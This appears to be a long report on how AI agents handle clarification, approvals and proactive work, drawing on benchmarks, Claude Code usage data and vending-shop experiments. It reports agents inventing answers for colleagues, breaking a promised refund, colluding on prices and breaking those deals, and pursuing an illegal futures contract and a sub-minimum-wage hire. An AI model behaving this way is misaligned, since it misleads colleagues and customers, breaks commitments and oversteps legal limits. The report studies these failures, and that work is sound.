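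If every action required approval, people would soon stop reading the requests. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes letting agents read low-risk information without approval, while keeping a log of what they read, and requiring fresh approval for payments, deletions, permission changes, software releases and messages to outsiders. Each request should show what the agent intends to do and which sources led to that decision. The paper leaves open how many requests a person can handle before they start approving them without thinking.

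Requiring approval for every message to outsiders would be a problem for the renewals, because the analyst writes to suppliers all day. The company could authorize requests for quotes in advance and require approval only for accepting a quote. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* warns that escalation achieves little if approvers lack the time, context or expertise to judge what they are asked to approve.

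### How often agents notice a gap

Researchers usually test whether agents ask when they should by removing information from a task and seeing whether the agent requests it. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) did this with 500 software issues, which are written reports of problems to fix in a program. GPT-4o shortened each issue to leave out important details, and also played a user who had the full version.

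In one experiment, each model received either a full or a shortened issue and could ask questions. Claude Sonnet 4 was the best at telling full issues from shortened ones. When told only that it could ask questions, it asked none on 44% of the shortened issues and asked needlessly on 8% of the full ones. When told that questions were critical to success, these figures fell to 18% and 3%. With the same encouragement, Llama 3.1 70B began asking about almost everything, while Qwen 3 Coder never asked. The missing information should have been easy to notice, because the shortened issues contained fewer technical details than vague issues written by real users.

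In another experiment, the agents had to ask questions, and they solved up to 74% more issues than when they worked from the shortened issues alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its score on the full issues. Because asking was mandatory, this experiment shows how much the answers helped, but it doesn't test whether the agents could judge when to ask.

The best questions were about things the agent could not find out itself. The Claude Sonnet models looked through the code before asking what behavior the user wanted. Claude Sonnet 4 obtained nearly as much new information with about four questions per issue as Qwen 3 Coder did with six. DeepSeek-V2 often asked about technical details that a user might not know. Similarly, the renewals analyst should look up last year's price in the database but ask a colleague about an unwritten agreement with a supplier.

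Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, made the gaps harder to spot. Their 300 tasks involve software or database queries, and each has three to five gaps where information is missing, ambiguous or contradictory. For example, one database task is to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick". A simulated expert supplies the missing information only if the agent asks about one of the gaps.

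An agent discovers many gaps only while doing the work. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the instructions for the database tasks but not explore the database, the share of gaps it resolved by asking fell from 61% to 11%. An agent therefore can't ask all its questions at the start.

Trinh and colleagues score the questions by recall, the share of gaps that the agent resolves by asking, and precision, the share of its questions that are about a gap. They combine the two as:

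Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five gaps could have 80% recall but only 8% precision, for a score of 14.5%. In the table, a task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model and type of task | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
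| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.4, database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, database | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4, software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, software | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |

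(The paper's text gives the best scores with questions as 38% for databases and 12% for software, slightly different from its table.)

The drops are steep partly because an agent has to resolve every gap to solve a task. If Claude Opus 4.6 had an independent 61% chance of resolving each of four gaps, it would resolve all four in only 14% of attempts. It would have a 36% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts, which is close to its actual 39.3%. Trinh and colleagues also kept only tasks that models could almost never solve without asking. In ordinary work, many guesses turn out to be right, so the benchmark probably exaggerates how often poor judgment about asking ruins a task. Even so, these models missed many gaps that mattered.

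### How much the answers help, and when

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed information from tasks in three existing benchmarks, MCP-Atlas (software tool use), TheAgentCompany (a simulated office) and SWE-Bench Pro (software repair). The last two columns show the share of MCP-Atlas tasks that each model solved at least once in three attempts.

| Model | Asked, MCP-Atlas | Asked, TheAgentCompany | Asked, SWE-Bench Pro | Solved without questions | Solved with questions |
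|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 48% | not given | 47% | 78% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% | 42% | 74% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% | 46% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% | 39% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% | 44% | 65% |

Every model did much better on MCP-Atlas when it could ask questions, but none got back to the 87% to 100% they had achieved with complete instructions. On the office tasks, asking added only 4 to 7 percentage points. How often the models asked also varied with the kind of work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked questions in 79% of its attempts at office tasks but only 11% of its attempts at software repairs.

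A common flaw was packing several requests into one question. Batching carries this risk, though a numbered list would probably avoid most of it. Pu and colleagues also found that vague wording, such as "the file", could do more harm than leaving a detail out, because it often led agents to make a wrong assumption with confidence.

They then changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's instructions to vary how much a question would inconvenience the user. When the instructions described a user who was waiting for questions, the model asked 266 questions in 300 attempts and earned 64.9% of the available credit. When they described a busy executive, it asked 124 questions and earned 56.0%. Questions to the executive gained more on average, so the model was somewhat selective about which ones to drop, but the lost credit shows that it also dropped some useful ones.

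An answer can come too late to help. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) supplied missing information at fixed points during the work, whether or not the agent had asked for it. On MCP-Atlas, agents without a clear goal solved 40% of the tasks at least once in three attempts. They solved 78% when given the goal 10% of the way through, but only 50% when given it 30% of the way through. By 70% of the way through, getting the goal no longer helped.

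When an input was missing, such as which file to use, the success rate was 33%. Supplying it 10% of the way through the task raised the rate to 46%, but supplying it at the 30% or 50% point raised it only to 36%. Gulati and colleagues conclude that this information stays useful until about halfway through, though most of the benefit was gone by the 30% point. The effect of timing also depends on the work. In software repair, a goal supplied 90% of the way through still raised the success rate from 46% to 71%, while on TheAgentCompany the timing of the goal made no clear difference. A late question can therefore still be worth asking, but the analyst should find out what "overpay" means before negotiating for a week.

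In a separate test on incomplete office tasks, the agents decided for themselves when to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Claude halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash had asked in 32% of attempts in Pu and colleagues' version of the same benchmark, so these rates depend heavily on the tasks chosen and the set-up.

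### Answering a colleague without grounds

An agent also has to judge whether it knows enough to answer other people's questions. Suppose the freight supplier asks when the company will sign, and nobody has told the analyst. If the analyst makes up a date, the supplier could reserve trucks based on it.

*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues) tested this in July 2025. It recorded agents at work, paused the recordings at moments when an agent was likely to invent a fact, and had different models choose the next action from that point. Another model, o4-mini, judged whether that action relied on made-up or misread information.

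In one case, an agent asked a simulated colleague to approve deleting some code repositories. The colleague asked a question that the agent could not know the answer to, and the agent replied "1-2 weeks", an estimate based on nothing it had seen. In another case, a colleague asked which department had organized a meeting. DeepSeek's chat model answered Engineering without any evidence, while Gemini 2.5 Flash asked the person who had assigned the task.

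In tests by Zhang and colleagues, models acted on invented information in 27% to 50% of cases when a colleague asked something they didn't know. The rate was 32% for GPT-4o, 33% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 37% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The differences between these three mean little, because o4-mini, which graded the responses, agreed with human judges only about 76% of the time. The rates also overstate how often this happens in ordinary work, since the tests deliberately focused on risky moments. All the models were old by late 2026.

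### Who stops whom in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports data on real use, mainly from its coding agent, Claude Code. People with around 10 sessions of experience interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (the stretches of work between its starting and stopping), and more experienced users did so in about 9%. Experienced users also let it run without approving each action in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. They seem to have moved from checking every step to watching and intervening when something went wrong.

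Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and the gap grew as the work got harder. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
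| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

About a third of the interruptions, or roughly two or three turns in a hundred, supplied context or corrections. A good question might have prevented some of these interruptions. The figure doesn't include wrong guesses that nobody noticed.

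Anthropic cautions that Claude may be asking at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions, and that Claude itself classified its reasons for asking. The data come from late 2025 and early 2026 and may not apply to work other than programming. In a wider sample of actions by customers' agents, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. When an action is easy to undo, the decision rule often favors going ahead. The renewals analyst would have less freedom to guess, because it can't take back an email that accepts a supplier's price.

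### Why training may reward guessing

If the reward depends only on the final result, reinforcement learning can teach an agent to guess instead of asking. Suppose a correct result earns 1 point, anything else earns 0, and nobody is available to answer questions. With a 30% chance of being right, a guess earns 0.3 points on average, while stopping to ask earns nothing. If a wrong result earned −1 point, the guess would average 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, and the agent would do better to stop.

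Trinh and colleagues argue that common benchmarks have the same flaw. They supply complete instructions and reward correct results, so an agent that guesses a missing requirement correctly scores the same as one that checked. Zhang and colleagues suspect that training on ordinary conversation also contributes, because it encourages models to give plausible answers. Both explanations are reasonable, but neither paper tested them by training the same model with different rewards for guessing. GPT-5.2 asks questions often, so a developer's training doesn't have to produce an agent that rarely asks.

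There is better evidence that training can improve the habit. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. *Asking What Matters* (2026) measures which kinds of missing information affect success on software tasks and uses the results to train models to ask better questions. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model using a reward derived from Ask-F1. The trained model resolved more gaps, asked more relevant questions and solved more tasks, and training on one type of task also helped with the other. Their reward covers missing, ambiguous and contradictory information but not whether the model has the authority to act, so a model could receive the maximum reward and still renew a contract that only the operations director may approve.

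## Choosing what to work on under an open-ended mandate

The manager's instruction, "Keep the renewals under control and don't let us overpay," is an open-ended mandate because it assigns an area of responsibility without specifying the tasks. The analyst has to decide that a contract deserves attention today before considering whether to ask about it. That decision draws on four abilities that people often lump together as "proactivity".

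| Ability | Example from the supplier renewals |
|---|---|
| Starting work unprompted | The freight contract is on the list for October, and the analyst begins in August without a reminder |
| Ranking known tasks | Packaging and freight both need a decision by Friday, so the analyst negotiates packaging and drops a planned negotiation over label software that costs $400 a year |
| Discovering tasks nobody listed | Two departments pay different prices for the same design software, and the analyst proposes a single contract |
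| Setting goals | Late deliveries turn out to cost more than high prices, and the analyst proposes making reliability the main aim of this year's negotiations |

It makes sense not to pursue savings on the label software, because even a 20% discount would save only $80 a year, and colleagues would spend hours comparing alternatives. The analyst renews it at the old price and mentions this in the weekly update, in case the manager has a reason to object.

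Strictly speaking, proactivity means starting useful work that nobody has explicitly requested. *ProactiveVA* (2025), a paper on a data-analysis assistant, gives a common definition with three parts: anticipating what the user needs, acting without a command, and aiming the help at the user's current or future goals. This definition covers discovering and starting work, but it takes the goals as given and provides no way to choose among needs when an agent has found ten and has time for three.

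An agent may be able to start work on time, find new work or set priorities without being able to do the other two. A calendar program can start every renewal 90 days before its deadline without assessing which ones matter. An agent might find twenty possible savings and spend the week on the smallest. In the CORPGEN experiments, agents worked on up to 46 office tasks at once, but people had chosen all of them.

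### What makes an agent act without a request

Just as an agent needs the harness to wake it when a reply arrives, it needs the harness to start it on work that nobody has requested. There are four common ways to arrange this:

- A scheduled wake-up starts the agent at a fixed time, such as nine o'clock every weekday. The agent may also set its own timers. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a report on an AI that runs office vending machines, includes a reminder tool among the agent's additions.
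- An event trigger starts the agent when something happens, such as an email from a supplier.
- With monitoring, a program checks a value at intervals and wakes the agent if it crosses a limit, for instance if a packaging quote is 10% above last year's price.
- Standing instructions are text that the harness supplies at every wake-up, such as "Look for contracts with a notice deadline in the next 90 days."

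The first three prompt the agent to act but don't help it judge what is important. Suppose forty emails arrive overnight, including a newsletter from the freight supplier and a notice that the same supplier is insolvent. Both set off the same trigger, a new message from a supplier, but the agent still has to recognize that the insolvency means replanning its whole week.

A developer can build some judgment of importance into the trigger, for example by waking the agent only for contracts above $20,000. But that judgment is the developer's, and it covers only the situations they foresaw. A $3,000 contract wouldn't wake the agent, even if it were for the one spare part that keeps the packaging line running. A contract that nobody entered in the database wouldn't wake it either, because a missing record doesn't cause an event. Standing instructions can express priorities more flexibly, but somebody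 has to write them and revise them when the business changes.

An agent that starts up many times a day must also be able to conclude, most of those times, that nothing is worth doing. *ProAgentBench* (2026), a test of when to offer help, describes a case in which a model correctly judged that the user needed no help when it answered directly. When it reasoned step by step, it concluded that the user did need help, based on an inference that the evidence didn't support.

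### When a proactive suggestion is worth making

Let b be the benefit of a useful intervention, c the cost of a needless one, and q the agent's precision, meaning the share of its interventions that are useful. Proactivity pays when:

q × b > (1 − q) × c, or q > c / (b + c)

Suppose a useful suggestion saves the company $45 after subtracting the manager's reading time, and a needless one wastes $15 of that time. The agent breaks even if 15 / 60, or 25%, of its suggestions are useful, so one that is wrong about half the time is still worth having. But needless suggestions also make people stop reading the agent's suggestions. If that raises the cost of each needless suggestion to $60, the break-even rate rises to 60 / 105, or 57%.

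Precision alone isn't enough, because an agent that rarely speaks up misses chances to help. The table compares two invented agents over a week with ten real needs. Recall is the share of those needs that an agent catches.

| Agent | Useful suggestions | Needless suggestions | Weekly value if a needless one costs $15 | Weekly value if it costs $60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager: 98% recall, 48% precision | 9.8 | 10.6 | $282 | −$196 |
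| Cautious: 60% recall, 80% precision | 6.0 | 1.5 | $248 | $180 |

The eager agent is slightly better if false alarms do little harm and much worse if they do a lot. An employer therefore needs to know how much harm a false alarm does before choosing between the two agents.

There is some evidence that a needless idea does harm beyond the time it takes to read. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) includes a study of 30 people whose trust fell sharply after an intervention that didn't fit what they wanted, even when its outcome was correct. They preferred an agent to help while they were away from their work, even imperfectly, because this let them stay focused. The renewals agent could therefore collect its ideas in one note at the end of the day. If a needless idea then wastes only $3, the threshold falls to about 6%. This works for duplicate software licenses, but not for a notice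 deadline at noon.

The threshold is also higher when the agent acts instead of suggesting, because a termination letter is much harder to undo once the supplier has received it than when it is still a draft. The agent may not have the authority to send the letter anyway.

### Tests of proactive assistance

*Proactive Agent* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced one of the first benchmarks for this kind of help. The agent sees a stream of events from a user's coding, writing or daily life, such as keystrokes, new emails and visited web pages. After each event, it either proposes a task or stays silent. It is right if it proposes a task the user would accept, or stays silent when the user needs nothing. A model trained on people's judgments predicts whether the user would accept.

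| Model | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.1% | 48.2% | 64.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 35.3% | 52.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 45.4% | 62.0% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 27.5% | 37.3% | 31.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.9% | 38.2% | 55.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained for the task | 99.1% | 49.8% | 66.3% |
| Qwen2 7B | 98.0% | 44.0% | 60.7% |
| Qwen2 7B, trained for the task | 100% | 49.8% | 66.5% |

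(The benchmark's recall also counts some cases of correct silence, so it isn't quite the share of real needs that the agent caught.)

GPT-4o behaved essentially like the eager agent in the previous example. An agent can easily achieve high recall by proposing something after every event, because it never misses a need by staying silent. GPT-4o mini offered help even when a user had only switched between programs. Training on thousands of examples raised precision by 6 to 12 percentage points, but half the proposals were still unwanted.

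Lu and colleagues tried two remedies. When GPT-4o could offer three tasks at once, precision rose to 64%, but a set counted as correct if the user wanted any one of the three, and the user would have had to read them all. When GPT-4o got feedback on a draft proposal before showing it to the user, precision rose to 55% and recall fell to 57%, largely because models tended to propose nothing after any criticism.

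These models are old, but the pattern persisted in early 2026. In *ProAgentBench*, most configurations had a recall above 93% and a precision between about 50% and 60%. If users needed help in about half the cases, an agent that always offered it would score 50% precision and 100% recall, so many of these models would have done little better.

Precision can also drop when an agent moves from a test to an office where people need help less often. An agent might speak up at 95% of the moments when somebody needs help and 40% of the moments when nobody does. If half the moments call for help, its precision is 70%. If only one in twenty does, the same agent's precision is 11%.

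Newer benchmarks test more than whether an agent should speak up. *HALO* (2026) also tests when it should act and how far it should go, and covers four kinds of need. In the renewals, these might include a missing quote that will hold up an approval (a dependency), an approver on leave (a blockage), an automatic renewal (a risk), and a discount for signing two contracts together (an opportunity). Dependencies and blockages are easier to spot because a task is already waiting. In the multi-day simulations of *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, 23 combinations of model and harness differed substantially in how well they helped, timed their work and kept the user's trust. Language models acting as judges often failed to distinguish good work from trustworthy behavior, so automatic scores in this area call for caution.

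In these tests, the agent judges which proposals are worth making, but otherwise it does little ranking and sets no goals of its own. The best evidence on ranking and goal-setting comes from experiments in which an agent runs a business.

### Vending-Bench: a simulated year in business

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, designed *Vending-Bench* (2025) to measure long-term coherence by having an agent run a simulated vending machine, which involves many simple subtasks. The benchmark also tests how the agent chooses its work, because nobody gives it a list of tasks. The agent has to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and decide what to do next.

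In the current version, the agent aims to end a simulated year with as much money as possible, and nobody directs it. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the updated simulation includes dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, and a model's score is its average balance over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000.

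TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports results of $3,591 for GPT-5.2, $5,478 for Gemini 3 and $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.6 result is about an eighth of Andon Labs' estimate, but that estimate was calculated rather than based on a person playing the game, so the gap may be smaller than it looks.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 promised a refund to a customer who had bought an expired snack, then decided not to pay it because every dollar mattered. Dropping this task was good prioritization given the single aim of making money, but a real shop owner would have expected the agent to know that keeping promises was part of the job.

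Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a later test in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines for a simulated year and could email each other under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, though this isn't directly comparable with the earlier scores because the rivals were different.

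*AutoVend* (2026) gives one agent 20 vending machines in places such as factories, campuses and offices, with a shared warehouse. Every restocking visit costs money, so the agent must choose which machines to visit. Four of the five agents tested did worse than a fixed set of inventory rules.

### Project Vend and the shops that followed

Anthropic and Andon Labs moved the experiment into Anthropic's San Francisco office in early 2025. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes part of the instructions, which made Claude Sonnet 3.7 the owner of a vending machine and told it to make a profit by stocking popular products. This first phase lasted one month, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Concludes Project Vend After Shopkeeping AI’s Operational Failures*. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the products and prices, while Andon Labs employees did the physical work.

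Claudius took up requests quickly but did little to work out which were worthwhile, and it lost money. Anthropic reports that when someone offered it $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It put its effort instead into metal cubes, which an employee had requested as a joke, and sold them at a loss. Its new preorder service also came from an employee's suggestion.

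The second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, used Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5. The business grew to three cities, and weekly losses became rare. One of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering a product request. People decided that this step mattered and wrote it into the procedure.

The team also added a second agent as chief executive and gave it a tool for setting goals. The chief executive announced a quarterly revenue target of $15,000 when the business had taken in about $2,650. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive tripled the number of refunds and approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it denied. Anthropic concluded that the business may have made money in spite of its chief executive. Both agents ran on the same model and had many of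 the same blind spots, so the chief executive was poorly placed to correct the other agent.

The agents also found work they should have left alone. They welcomed an employee's proposal to fix a price for onions months in advance, until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. People approved purchases, stocked the shelves and rescued the agents from situations like these.

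In 2026, Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate credit card and the task of running a shop with two human employees, in premises the company had leased for three years (Observer, *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store*, 2026). SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that the only parameters were to stay under $100,000 and turn a profit. Luna chose the shop's name, logo, interior and stock, which included books, candles and games, and hired the staff. It then failed to schedule anyone for the opening day and had to find someone at the last minute. People signed the lease, helped with permits and formally employed the staff.

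*On Running a Real Business*, Luna's own account after 13 days, mentions agreements to sell local artists' work and a new book club. If the account is accurate, these are good examples of tasks nobody had listed. They didn't make the shop profitable, at least at first. The Ukrainian site bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект* relays a Bloomberg report that the shop had lost about $13,000, and Luna's estimate that it needs to earn about $500 a day to break even. Rent alone is about $250 a day. A newspaper reporter visited in September, and the story's headline, as given in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), describes a shop with no customers that is losing money fast. Many new shops run by people also lose money, and Andon Labs never expected this one to make much.

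An agent at Andon Labs' café in Stockholm ordered 120 eggs although the kitchen has no stove (Andon Labs, quoted in Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*). It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. In both cases the agent acted on what it took to be a need without being told to, which a proactivity benchmark might have rewarded.

In spring 2025, the AI Village, a public experiment by the group AI Digest, gave four agents about a month to choose a charity and raise as much money for it as they could. Each agent had its own computer, and they shared a group chat. They chose Helen Keller International and raised about $2,000. The organizers had set the goal, and the agents weren't entirely on their own because spectators could write to them in the chat.

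### Research as a test of choosing work

Researchers often have to choose which ideas to pursue, because most ideas fail. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

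By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, but high-level planning was a minimal share of the agents' output. Measuring by output somewhat understates planning, since a decision about what to study can take one sentence and the resulting code thousands of lines. More tellingly, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI made these measurements itself, using an AI classifier. It doesn't break down the interventions, so some may have been small technical corrections.

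Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents much more freedom. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 to answer the central question of each of two unpublished papers by writing a paper good enough for a leading AI conference. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional money for computing, and full internet access. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the results.

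| | Language model "personas" | Detecting shifts in tabular data |
|---|---|---|
| Authors' overall score | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
| Time spent exploring ideas | 5 hours of a planned 42 | Settled on its main finding 40 hours early |
| Share of model budget used | Just over a third | About 40% |

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Of the eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand about this, nine wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. People fixed one bug in the harness, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing, but didn't suggest what to investigate.

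The agents went wrong in choosing what to investigate. Their first ideas resembled those of the original authors, so finding promising tasks wasn't the main problem. But they started with the most ambitious idea, tried it on a small or artificial dataset and abandoned it when the test failed. They did the same with the next ideas until only the weakest was left. Viet Nguyen, one of the reviewing authors, objected that an agent had tested a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed.

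The agents then held on to the weak idea. Other AI systems reviewed their drafts many times, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. It found many of the flaws that the human experts later considered fatal, but listed them alongside minor complaints, and the agents gave them all similar weight. They added caveats instead of starting again, although more than half the budget was left. The agents failed to rank the problems by severity, as the renewals analyst would if they treated a missed notice deadline and a typing error as equally important.

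Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness and saw nearly all the same problems, but they have not yet reported results for newer models. They disagree among themselves about whether the cause is a lack of creativity, poor judgment or a tendency to get locked into an early belief, and each would need a different remedy.

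### Do employers want agents to choose?

One answer is that this hardly matters, because employers don't want agents to set goals. A company wants to know who set its goals and to be able to hold that person responsible. OpenAI has some of the most capable agents in the world, and people still set its research priorities. The vending experiments also show that an agent free to invent new lines of business may invent an illegal one. On this view, a drop-in remote worker should be excellent at assigned work and leave the choice of goals to its manager.

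Most senior jobs consist largely of deciding what to work on. A company hires a head of procurement to work out which contracts deserve attention. If her manager had to list her tasks every morning, the manager would be doing the hardest part of her job. Some companies want agents to make these decisions too. Observer reports that Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, has said the company's vision is to automate every part of an organization.

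The first view is persuasive about goals, but it supports a narrower conclusion than it seems to. An employer can keep the right to set goals and still need a worker who starts on time, ranks tasks sensibly and notices tasks nobody listed. An ongoing assignment of the kind Xu and colleagues describe could cover these duties. For the renewals, the manager could ask the worker to meet every deadline and explain any price increase above 5%, then review the arrangement after three months.

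An agent could do the analyst's job on these terms without setting any goals, though it would still have to recognize that packaging matters more than label software. It couldn't replace the head of procurement, who has to decide whether the company should buy from so many suppliers.

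## Which missing capability limits agents most

The analyst's job needs all of these capabilities, and researchers disagree about which one limits agents most. They also mean different things by this. The most limiting capability could be the one agents are worst at, the one whose improvement would raise their output most, or the one that is hardest to improve.

### A calculation with three answers

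Suppose a renewal goes well only if the agent does four things right. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Ability | Chance of getting it right | Renewals that go well after a perfect repair | The same, if the manager sets priorities | Years needed for the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing what matters | 60% | 68% | 68% | 3 |
| Remembering rules and promises | 80% | 51% | 86% | 1 |
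| Learning from corrections | 90% | 46% | 76% | 8 |
| Operating the software | 95% | 43% | 72% | 1 |

If the four abilities are independent, the agent alone handles 0.60 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95, or 41%, of the renewals well. Making one ability perfect divides this figure by that ability's success rate. So if the job needs all four abilities and nobody helps the agent, the most valuable one to fix is the least reliable, which here is choosing what matters.

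If the manager spends half an hour every Monday setting priorities, the share of renewals that go well rises to 68%. Better judgment would then save the manager that half hour but wouldn't make any more renewals go well, whereas perfect memory would raise the share to 86%. Judgment is still the agents' weakest capability, but fixing memory would now help most, and learning is still the hardest to fix.

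Employers can make up for some gaps in an agent's abilities more easily than others. Someone can set an agent's priorities in half an hour a week, but an agent that never learns needs correcting for as long as it works there. An ability that agents have to a fair degree can therefore limit them more than one they mostly lack, if people can't easily make up for the shortfall. The best-known argument about what limits agents relies on a claim like this.

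### Patel's argument for learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel made the argument in June 2025, in an essay for his Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He had spent perhaps more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, pick clips to post and co-write essays, and he rated them 5 out of 10. These tasks are short and involve only text, so neither long projects nor computer use can explain the mediocre results. His explanation has four premises:

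1. People are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and keep making small improvements. Raw intelligence matters less.
2. Models don't improve in this way. After Patel has rewritten several paragraphs of a draft, a model starts to make good suggestions, but it loses this understanding when the session ends.
3. Better prompts can't make up for it. Imagine teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes on what went wrong. No student would learn to play from the notes.
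4. Training a model separately for each skill can't make up for it either. Patel's video editors got better by noticing what his audience liked, and nobody had to design exercises for every part of their work.

He concluded that if AI progress stopped in mid-2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would go away. Models would do many subtasks passably, but companies couldn't use them as employees.

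Patel (2025) supports the fourth premise with an example in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. A biologist told him that her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that it would be easy to train a model for it. Patel thinks this misses the point because each laboratory prepares slides in its own way, and the biologist will have a different small problem next week. He argues that building a training program for each case would cost more than it saved, whereas a person learns the skill from a few remarks.

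The saxophone is a poor model for much office work, because playing it is a physical skill, unlike following a rule about competing quotes. Patel has a better example from his own programming. Claude Code would sometimes undo an improvement that they had worked hard on together, because the session summary left out the reason for it. *Delivery, Not Storage* found the same weakness in summaries, but also showed that a harness can avoid it by keeping the facts separately. Patel's example is therefore evidence against one kind of notes, not against notes in general.

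The first premise combines two kinds of learning. An editor learns the craft over years, and then learns what the owner of one channel wants. Developers can teach a model the craft once for all its users, but they can't do this with one employer's preferences, so Patel's argument is strongest for the second kind.

Patel also notes that AI companies pay for practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argues that this would be pointless if the companies expected models to learn such things on the job soon. That doesn't quite follow, since teaching a model a common tool once would still save every customer from having to teach it. Patel accepts this for browsers and terminals, but claims that most jobs need far more company-specific skill than people realize.

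### Replies from Greenblatt and others

In a reply to Dwarkesh Patel's essay, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed with much of it, including that mass automation of office work would need further progress. But he thought that on many tasks, and probably most useful ones, agents were limited by something other than an inability to learn on the job. In mid-2025, agents couldn't match a programmer who had three hours, and he attributed this mostly to their being confused or bad at acting as agents. He thought ordinary fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably solve the problems Patel had with podcast tasks, but that nobody had yet turned it into an easy-to-use feature.

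Greenblatt also disputed the fourth premise. In his view, people at work mostly notice that something went well or badly and adjust, and reinforcement learning could do much the same. Models are worse at this because they can't reliably tell whether they have done well and they learn less from each experience. He thinks both are differences of degree that are already shrinking.

Events since then partly support him. The software tasks that agents can complete grew from about 3 hours long for GPT-5 to reportedly about a workweek for GPT-6 Astra, although the models' weights stay fixed during use. So a lack of learning on the job can't have been what limited agents to three-hour tasks. However, these tasks require little knowledge of any one employer, and Patel's argument is about work that depends on such knowledge.

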